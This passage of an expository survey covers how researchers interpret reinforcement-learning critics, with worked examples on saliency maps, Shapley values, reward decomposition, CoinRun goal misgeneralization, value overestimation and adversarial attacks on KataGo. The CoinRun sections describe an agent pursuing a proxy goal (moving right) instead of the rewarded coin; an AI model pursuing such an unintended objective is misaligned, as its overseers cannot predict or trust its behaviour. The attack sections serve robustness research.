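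Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible claims by changing the game. Their agent had a policy and a critic. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map lit up around a gap that the ball had opened in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. If so, the map should light up around a tunnel anywhere. But the pattern changed when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle, so the response depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

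In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it repeatedly or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play by different amounts, but the score's brightness stayed much the same, and differences in brightness were only weakly correlated with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The score therefore affected the agent's play, but the map didn't show how much. Enemies also seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player, but the researchers found no consistent relationship when they measured this, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

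The estimates can also respond to patterns that no person would notice. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the small changes to an Atari game image that would most quickly make a Q-network prefer a different action. For a new image $\hat s$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\max_a Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a_{\text{old}})$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ is the action that the network preferred before the change. Even networks trained to resist such manipulation had sensitive directions, and these varied more over time than in ordinary networks. A map that highlights an enemy can therefore be correct about the region and still mislead people about what the network detects there.

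Hilton and colleagues' work comes closer to an explanation because the edits had the predicted effects over thousands of levels. But their accounts of individual images, such as the false coin, rest on attribution alone. An experimenter could test the false-coin account by repainting the yellow-brown shape and checking whether the critic's estimate still jumps.

### Explaining the action, the outcome and the prediction

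Even a perfectly reliable attribution of a value estimate explains only a prediction. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) show in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that the same input can matter differently to the agent's action, to the return it gets, and to a prediction of that return. They measure each effect with Shapley values, a method from game theory that reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the result changes with each, and averages the changes over every possible order.

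In their example, a car reaches a junction where a sign points right to its destination, 10 miles away. The car turns right, and at the next junction a sign points left with 2 miles to go. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the values of the two junctions are 8 and 9. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route.

Suppose the car follows arrows and ignores distances. At the first junction, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so it gets all the credit for the action. It gets no credit for the return, because a left turn would have earned the same return. For the prediction, someone who can't see the sign would estimate 8.5, the average of the two junctions. Seeing either the arrow or the distance identifies the first junction and lowers the estimate to 8. The arrow therefore contributes −0.5 if revealed first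 and 0 if revealed second, an average of −0.25, and so does the distance. The value attribution gives the distance, which the car ignores, as much weight as the arrow.

The result also depends on how the calculation fills in hidden inputs. Beechey and colleagues use situations the agent actually meets, so an input can get credit just for being correlated with something else. Filling in each input independently avoids this but can create signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles to go.

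Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a more extreme case. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so the correct value of every position it meets is zero. Attributing that value to the squares gives each one zero, including the two the opponent has filled in a row that the agent must block. Attributing the outcome gives those two squares the most credit, because the agent would lose if it couldn't see them.

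Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation. A 4-by-4 Minesweeper board has 16 inputs, which give 65,536 subsets to consider, and this was close to the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could calculate exactly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each subset also requires an average over the whole space of inputs, and develops approximations. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) designs the critic so that each input's contribution can be computed from the critic's parameters.

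Another approach is to make the value estimate simple enough to read directly. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, fit a linear or quadratic function to it and use that function to add shaping rewards during training. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the function assigned importance to having the passenger on board. Picking up the passenger makes sense as a subgoal, but any accurate value estimate should rise at that point because the final reward is closer.

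*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a PPO agent to steer a language model by choosing sparse autoencoder features, and tracks the critic's estimate as the model generates text. According to the paper, concepts missing from the autoencoder will also be missing from the method's logs.

### One estimate for each part of the reward

Many reward functions add up several parts, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for using fuel. Value decomposition gives the critic a separate output for each part. If the reward is $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, the action values add up in the same way:

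$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent in the corridor loses 1 at every time step and is three steps from a coin worth 10. Its coin estimate is 8.1 and its penalty estimate is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, for a total of 5.39. If the agent stood still for one time step first, the estimates would be 7.29 and −3.439, for a total of 3.851. Walking on is better by 1.539, of which 0.81 comes from reaching the coin sooner and 0.729 from the smaller penalty. The estimates add up to the correct total only if every $Q_i$ is calculated for the same future policy. Some earlier methods instead calculated each estimate as if the agent would later pursue that part of the reward alone.

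In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used these differences to explain choices, and looked for the smallest set of reasons sufficient to justify an action. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher with two reward parts, labelled "Gopher" and "Ground". The estimate for moving left was 0.396 higher than for moving left while firing on the Gopher part and 0.047 lower on the Ground part, so the Gopher part alone is enough to explain the preference for moving left.

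MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to agents with a separate actor that learns from the critic. They measured a part's influence by how much the critic's push on the action would change without it. Because the parts add up, this is the slope of that part alone:

$$I_i = \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a (Q - w_i Q_i) \rVert = \lambda\, \lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i \rVert$$

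where $\lambda$ is a step size. A part with a very high value has no influence if its value is the same whatever the agent does. A large estimate can therefore be irrelevant to the choice at hand.

In a simulated moon landing, the estimate for the landing bonus went flat just before the bonus arrived. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observed changed in between. When MacGlashan and colleagues added a timer to the observations, the correlation between the estimated and actual return at the end of the episode rose from 0.52 to almost 1. The estimate for crashing was sometimes positive, though crashing could only lower the score. Forcing that estimate to stay negative made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

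In another task, a two-legged robot had to cross rough ground. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and agents could get stuck standing still. The researchers cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to 1, and the robot made more progress early on. The decomposed critic helped explain the behaviour because the actor was learning from it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between critic and behaviour is weaker in methods that train the policy on actual returns, and that their influence measure needs action values. A standard PPO critic estimates only state values, so the measure can't be applied to it directly.

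Researchers can also split an action value by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains a network to predict the expected reward at each future step, which would distinguish a coin worth 10 in three steps from one worth 8.1 now. The method can then produce a saliency map for a single future reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the estimate by both time and reward part. These methods need someone to define the parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do this by rewriting the reward function's code to return each part separately.

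Splitting an estimate by type of reward can still give a misleading picture of the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed an agent playing a simple strategy game to 124 people with no training in AI. Some of them also saw bars showing the agent's estimate for each of six types of reward. The estimates for damage to friendly forces were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, said the agent seemed afraid of penalties it had no reason to expect.

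The trained agent apparently never attacked friendly forces unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced the estimates to the learning algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy that the agent follows during training, including random exploratory actions, some of which hit friendly forces. Exploration stopped after training, but the estimates were still lowered by mistakes that the agent no longer made.

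## When the critic and the policy favour different outcomes

The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues studied had a coin detector, and coins usually raised its value estimate. Yet the same agent runs past the coin when the coin is moved away from the end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discovered this behaviour in agents they had trained themselves, then ran Hilton's published agent in the altered levels with the same result. For a later version of the paper, they examined the critic and the policy separately and found that both had failed to generalise, but in different ways.

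### Coin, wall or moving right

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right. The policy and the value head shared one convolutional network with no memory. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it collected the coin only when it happened to run into it.

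To see whether the critic had made the same mistake, Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the value estimates. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also made attribution maps by calculating how the estimate would change with each pixel, and these highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because some attributions had puzzling signs, as in Hilton's work, and the researchers therefore relied only on their size. They say the coin might still matter somewhat.

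The critic therefore responds to the end wall. It's harder to tell whether the policy is heading for the wall, because an agent that seeks the wall and an agent that only moves right both end up pressed against it. *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent, trained in the same way, that jumps against the right wall forever while the coin lies in view behind the agent. That agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it probably collected most of its coins in passing.

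Koch and colleagues separated the two possibilities by making the end wall passable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent kept going through the wall, as it did all 114 times it reached a passable one. A policy that sought the situations its critic rated highest would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

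| Objective | Ordinary level | Coin moved to the middle | Passable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Runs past the coin | Passes through and keeps going |

Training rewarded the first objective, the critic's estimates fit the second, and the policy's behaviour fits the third. All three lead to the same place in an ordinary level, so they were indistinguishable during training.

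Koch and colleagues describe moving right as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the critic learned the wall as a stand-in for the coin and the policy learned moving right as a stand-in for the wall. Their training settings make this plausible. They used a discount factor of 0.999 and generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$, so a coin 100 steps away contributes directly to the advantage of the current action with a weight of only

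$$(0.999 \times 0.95)^{100} \approx 0.005$$

Early in a level, training reinforces a step to the right almost entirely because the critic's estimate rises soon afterwards. The policy can learn to move right from those rises. But it doesn't have to compare estimates when it acts, so a fall in the estimate doesn't by itself make the agent turn back.

The passable wall is strong evidence about the policy, which passed through every time, but weaker evidence that the critic has an "objective" of its own. Even a critic that was perfectly accurate in training would give its highest value estimate just before the wall, because that's where the coin was. The view from beyond the wall is unlike anything in training, so the drop there may be an error. The test does show that someone who read the agent's goal from the peak of its value estimate would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

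Koch and colleagues point out that this kind of mismatch could occur even if the critic had learned the true value function, so it remains possible in studies where the critic looks good. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tests a PPO critic in the survival game Crafter by editing one part of the observation and holding the rest fixed. The critic's estimates reflected that a visible diamond is useful only with an iron pickaxe, that a plant has to be ripe before the agent eats it, and that the value of water depends on how thirsty the agent is. This is a stricter test than comparing averages over images, but it tests only the critic. Finding out what agents value, which is the paper's hope, would also require testing the policy.

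More varied training can fix the policy's mistake. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as that share grew. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Both results concern behaviour, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with and without a coin to find out whether the critic had also improved.

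### Hilton's comments on the first analysis

Koch and colleagues analysed Hilton's published agent with Hilton's own attribution tools before they had the 950 images and the passable wall. In the altered levels, the coin generally no longer got positive attribution. The method also no longer found a feature that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. Koch and colleagues called these results somewhat inconclusive.

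Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several points about the interpretability work. One was that his agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different version in Procgen, so the images were less familiar to the agent than the group had realised. This doesn't affect the published result, because Koch and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on Procgen levels.

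Two more comments concerned how the group had found its features. The first was that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the most important features and to calculate attributions, so it might have left out a coin feature with a weak but real effect. The second was that the images that activate a feature most are extreme examples, so coins can appear in nearly all of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. Neither comment applies to the average value estimates, which don't involve choosing features.

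Hilton's remaining point does bear on the published result. If the coin has less effect on the value estimate in the altered levels, the earlier layers may not detect a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may detect it but give it little weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The 950 images show that the coin hardly affects the estimate, but they can't separate these explanations. The distinction also matters for the policy, which shares those earlier layers. The agent may run past a moved coin because it can't see it, which is a perceptual problem, or despite seeing it, which is closer to having a different goal.

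### Why the critic and the policy need different information

The critic and the policy can diverge because predicting a return often requires information that choosing an action doesn't. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, so the best action is the same. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values at the start would be about 7.9 and 6.1.

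The parts of the opening scene that matter for play don't show how long the level is. But one level has a black background and the other a blue one, so the critic can learn that black means a higher return. This helps on the training levels but not on new ones. The value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line through a Ninja level, as they did for Hilton's CoinRun agents trained on few levels. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way.

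Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels of two other games. With more levels, the agents scored better on new levels and their critics made larger errors at the end of training. A critic that predicts training returns very accurately may therefore have memorised the levels, so its accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust it as a guide to the agent's goals.

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The policy only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, while a perfect critic needs the number of parts left, which depends on the level. If the network kept only the information the critic needs, the agent couldn't tell good parts from bad, and its best option would be to reject everything.

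They then measured what real networks keep, using mutual information. For features $Z$ and returns $V$ it is

$$I(Z;V) = H(Z) + H(V) - H(Z,V)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is how much seeing the features reduces uncertainty about the return. If four returns are equally likely, features that identify the right one carry 2 bits of information about it, features that narrow it down to two carry 1 bit, and unrelated features carry none. Garcin and colleagues used the return the agent actually went on to collect, so the measure doesn't depend on the critic being right.

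The table gives their results for PPO on Procgen, as changes from a network that the policy and critic share.

| Information in the features about | Separate policy network | Separate critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

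Most of this fits the assembly line. The policy network specialises in actions and discards much of the rest, while the critic network tracks the level and how one situation leads to the next. If the critic follows cues to how far the agent has got and the policy follows cues to the next action, moving the coin or opening the wall can disrupt them differently. However, the CoinRun agent's policy and critic shared most of their network, so a mismatch does not require separate networks.

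Researchers disagree about whether separation also improves play. Raileanu and Fergus argue that splitting the networks alone leaves the policy's training signal too noisy, so they add a second task, predicting the advantage. Garcin and colleagues found that plain PPO improved when they split the networks. According to *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), splitting doesn't always help much unless the agent also collects data from many copies of the environment at once. This may explain some of the disagreement.

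### Does the policy network hold a value estimate of its own?

One row of the table shows that the separate policy network also gained information about the return, which doesn't fit the assembly-line picture. If the policy had developed its own value estimate, researchers could read that estimate and worry less about the critic.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy network might have learned to extract value from the critic's estimates, which feed into its updates, or the critic might have steered the agent towards situations where the screen reveals more about the return. To test these, they divided the value information in the policy's features by the value information in the images. The policy extracted 89.3% of what was available in the shared network and 90.1% in the separate one, a difference well within the margin of error. The policy network therefore held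 more value information because the images it saw contained more, not because it had become better at extracting it.

Although 90% is high, mutual information counts information in any form, including forms that no later layer could easily use, and much of it may come from things the policy tracks for other reasons, such as the agent's position. A second experiment by Raileanu and Fergus suggests that a policy can do without some of the information about value. They trained a second network to judge, from the policy's features, which of two observations in an episode came first, and trained the policy to make that judgement impossible. In many of these games the value rises steadily towards the end, so hiding the order should also hide much of the value. The policy's average score on new levels was 163.7 with this extra training and 162.3 without it, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100.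 The training did not measurably lower the policy's score, though it may have left some traces of the order in the features.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a value estimate in a policy directly. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and concentrated on one whose policy and critic had separate networks. They wanted a probe that needed no labels, so they made use of a symmetry. Pong is a zero-sum game, so if a situation $s$ is worth 0.6 to one player, the same situation seen from the other side, $s'$, is worth −0.6. They trained a probe $f$ on the network's activations to minimise

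$$L = \big(f(s) + f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big[(1-|f(s)|)^2 + (1-|f(s')|)^2\big]$$

The first part penalises the probe when its two outputs do not sum to zero. A probe that always outputs zero would avoid this penalty, so the second part pushes the outputs towards 1 and −1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly it does so.

The method had some success in the late layers of the critic, but in the policy network the probe detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features flip sign when the players swap places, so they satisfy the symmetry as well as value does. The second part of the loss even favours them, since it is $0.32\alpha$ for correct value estimates of 0.6 and −0.6, but zero for a probe that outputs 1 for "the ball is on my side" and −1 for "the ball is on the other side". Changing $\alpha$ didn't help much, and Dumas and colleagues never thoroughly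 tested their attempt to remove the two ball features from the activations.

Dumas and colleagues could find value in the policy network when they trained probes with labels, but the labels came from the output of a poor critic. Its estimates stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the player, so a probe could match them fairly well just by detecting a missed ball. They also didn't calculate how closely any of their probes matched the critic's output or the actual discounted reward, and instead judged the probes by watching their outputs during play. One reader suggested a useful further test, placing the paddle so that it misses the ball by larger and larger amounts and checking whether the probe's output behaves like expected reward.

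The Pong study therefore leaves the question open, and its failure without labels may reflect the loss as much as the policy. Language models offer more encouraging evidence that policies can carry such information, whether or not they use it to choose actions. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a small probe to predict expected reward from a language model's internal states.

### Measuring a policy's preferences from its behaviour

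To tell whether a critic and a policy disagree, researchers need to measure what the policy pursues without relying on the critic. The passable wall allowed this for one pair of goals. A more general approach is to offer the agent many choices and check whether its selections fit a consistent ranking.

It helps to check first whether the behaviour is goal-directed. In a small grid world, Koch and colleagues compared whether a path was better explained by an agent heading for a particular square or by a simple device reacting only to the kind of cell in front of it. A path that reliably went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. These paths were scripted, not produced by trained networks. The CoinRun policy would be a harder case because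 a simple device can also keep moving right, although jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies takes more than a reflex.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea of a ranking to 108 trained agents. Each learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze, and most were then trained to reach a different one. The experimenters then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects.

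They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that the agent should choose A 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The method counts episodes in which the agent reaches neither object as a third outcome, "nothing", and compares the outcomes two at a time. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 30 and neither in 10. It prefers A to B 67% of the time, A to nothing 86% of the time and B to nothing 75% of the time. The method then shifts the final scores to set "nothing" at zero, so an object's score also reflects how reliably the agent goes for it.

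An agent could easily make choices that no such scores describe, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The experimenters fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Training had rewarded only one object at a time, so nothing had required the agents' choices within new pairs to be this consistent.

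The scores also showed that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A mismatch with the critic is therefore quite likely, because in the second stage the critic learns to predict reward that comes only from the new goal, while the policy may still go for objects that resemble the old one. The agents in the study have a value head, so a researcher could test this by placing each object alone in a maze, averaging the value estimates and comparing their order with that of the Elo scores.

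The scores depend on the agents tested. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Koch and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. The 2026 study used one network design and trained each agent only once, so neither result necessarily holds for other agents.

Elo scores also rank only the options the experimenter offers. In CoinRun, a choice between the coin and a solid end wall would have given the wall a high score. Only the test with a passable wall showed that the wall wasn't the policy's goal either.

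## Value estimates in unfamiliar situations

The CoinRun critic's estimate may have dropped beyond the passable wall only because the scene was unfamiliar. Researchers understand fairly well why value estimates become inaccurate in unfamiliar situations, and in many agents these estimates tend to be too high.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the four isn't. It lies below a number $x$ only if all the estimates do. For $m$ actions, this has probability $((x+1)/2)^m$, so the expected maximum is

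$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = 1 - \int_{-1}^{1} \left(\frac{x+1}{2}\right)^m dx = 1 - \frac{2}{m+1} = \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With four actions this is 0.6, and with ten it is 0.82. Q-learning builds its training targets from the highest estimate in the next situation, so the targets are too high even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

Other kinds of error have the same effect. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, analyzed the case where all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors add up to zero. If the average squared error is $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With four actions and $C = 1/3$, the overestimate is at least a third of a point.

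They also showed that the errors can occur without noise. They fitted a curve for each of ten equally good actions, using exact true values at some points and leaving different gaps for each action. At almost every point, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible curve passed through every known point but made larger errors in the gaps, so fitting the training data perfectly does not prevent these errors.

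Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier situations. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the agent's estimates for four actions contain fresh errors of the same size at every step. In the last situation, the highest estimate is 0.6 too high on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes all four targets 0.54 too high one step earlier. Taking the maximum adds another 0.6, which brings the total error to 1.14. The total is 1.63 one step before that, and it approaches 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 over many steps.

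An equal error in every action's value estimate wouldn't change the agent's choices, but in practice the errors differ between actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the estimates of deep Q-networks in six Atari games with the discounted return that the trained agents actually earned. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games they were extremely high, and the agents' scores fell when the overestimation began.

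Double Q-learning reduces the problem by choosing the best next action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another:

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s_{t+1}, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s_{t+1}, a')\big)$$

In the four-action example, $Q_1$ gives the highest value to the action with the most positive error, but $Q_2$'s error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the bias of 0.6 disappears. The version for deep networks, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as $Q_2$, so the errors aren't fully independent. Its estimates on Atari were much closer to the true values, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial. Even two separate networks don't help if both make the same error on an action that neither was trained on.

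### Learning from fixed data

An agent that learns by acting can correct some of its own overestimates. If it values an action at 12 and then gets only 8, it lowers the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience can't try the action, so it can't make this correction. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes the resulting problem, extrapolation error, in which the agent gives unrealistic values to actions that are rare or missing in the data, and those values then enter its training targets.

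They give an example with two situations and two actions, A and B. Taking A in the first situation earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The data show an agent that behaves perfectly by taking A in the first situation and B in the second, over and over. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 5.26 in the first situation and B is worth 4.74 in the second. If the learner judges each action by the most similar recorded use of it, it also values A at 5.26 in the second situation, because the only recorded use of A had that value. The learner therefore prefers A to B in the second situation, where A earns nothing, even though its estimates for the recorded actions are all correct.

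Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, using the actor-critic method DDPG. In one experiment, two agents trained simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of an expert's actions. It soon began choosing other actions that it overrated, and failed to learn the task.

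Besides missing data, errors can arise because the data contains too few examples to represent chance outcomes correctly, or because training concentrates on situations that the new policy rarely meets. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in an environment without chance, recorded experience is enough to calculate a policy's value without error, whatever the reward, only if the policy keeps to actions in the data. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a separate model to propose actions like the recorded ones and uses the Q-network to choose among them. It matched or beat the policy that gathered the data in all their tests. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, found that the algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates.

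Conservative Q-learning changes the estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\big)$$

This penalty lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. The two effects cancel when the policy chooses each action as often as the recorded agent did. Suppose the recorded agent chose A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the agent being trained can store every estimate exactly, the penalty lowers the estimated value of a policy that always chooses B by $\alpha(1/0.1 - 1) = 9\alpha$ at each step. For a policy that always chooses A, the reduction is only $0.11\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value,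 although estimates for individual recorded actions can still be too high.

Another response is to train an ensemble of critics and use the lowest estimate, as TD3 does. This assumes that the critics will disagree about unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues compared the approaches on three sets of Hopper data. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual discounted return, so a positive number is an overestimate.

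| Method | Data from one mediocre policy | Mixed data | Mediocre and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.48 | −10.93 | −43.20 |
| Version that only lowers estimates | −156.70 | −22.87 | −151.36 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 4.32 | 1,399.46 | 65.93 |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |

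Twenty critics did far better than two, but their value estimates were still useless for predicting the return. Adding critics didn't always help. On the first set of data, the lowest estimate from ten critics was less accurate than the lowest from four. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained a policy to choose the actions on which an ensemble agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

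Conservative Q-learning creates a different problem for anyone reading the estimates, because a low value may mean that an action was rare in the data rather than that it leads to a bad outcome. The penalty also applies only in recorded situations, so it gives no guarantee about situations outside the data. The proofs don't cover deep networks in general.

*Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses the conservative penalty in a system that trains several agents together. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses the penalty's tendency to make estimates too pessimistic. Its method learns from longer stretches of recorded experience instead of single steps, and it outperformed single-step methods on a standard set of tasks. The method also pulls the estimates towards the value of the policy that gathered the data, so someone who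 reads such a critic may learn partly about that policy instead of the trained agent's.

### The attacks on KataGo

Strong agents trained on plenty of data also make errors like these. One example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that is far stronger than any human player and trained on an enormous number of games against itself. Its value head estimates the chance of winning, and the program looks ahead with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulated continuations per move.

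In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

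In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring and doesn't take them.

For most of such a game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's own estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident.

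The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, where a single move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably helps so slowly because it scores most of the positions it reaches with the same value network. It can correct the mistake only if a simulated game gets far enough for the network to evaluate the position correctly, which may mean looking ahead almost to the capture.

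Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. These results suggest where the network handles rings, but nobody has worked out the full mechanism.

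KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written examples, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training produced new adversaries that won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table also includes the undefended network and an early test by Wang and colleagues.

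| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

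The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when the network used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary. Another adversary beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in 4% at 4,096. Still, training a new attack often took a small fraction of the compute used to train the defended network. The new rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find them all about equally easy to defend against.

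KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks like KataGo's learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. The vision transformer had the same weakness, even though it doesn't have the same built-in preference for local patterns. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may rarely explore the positions that would expose the error.

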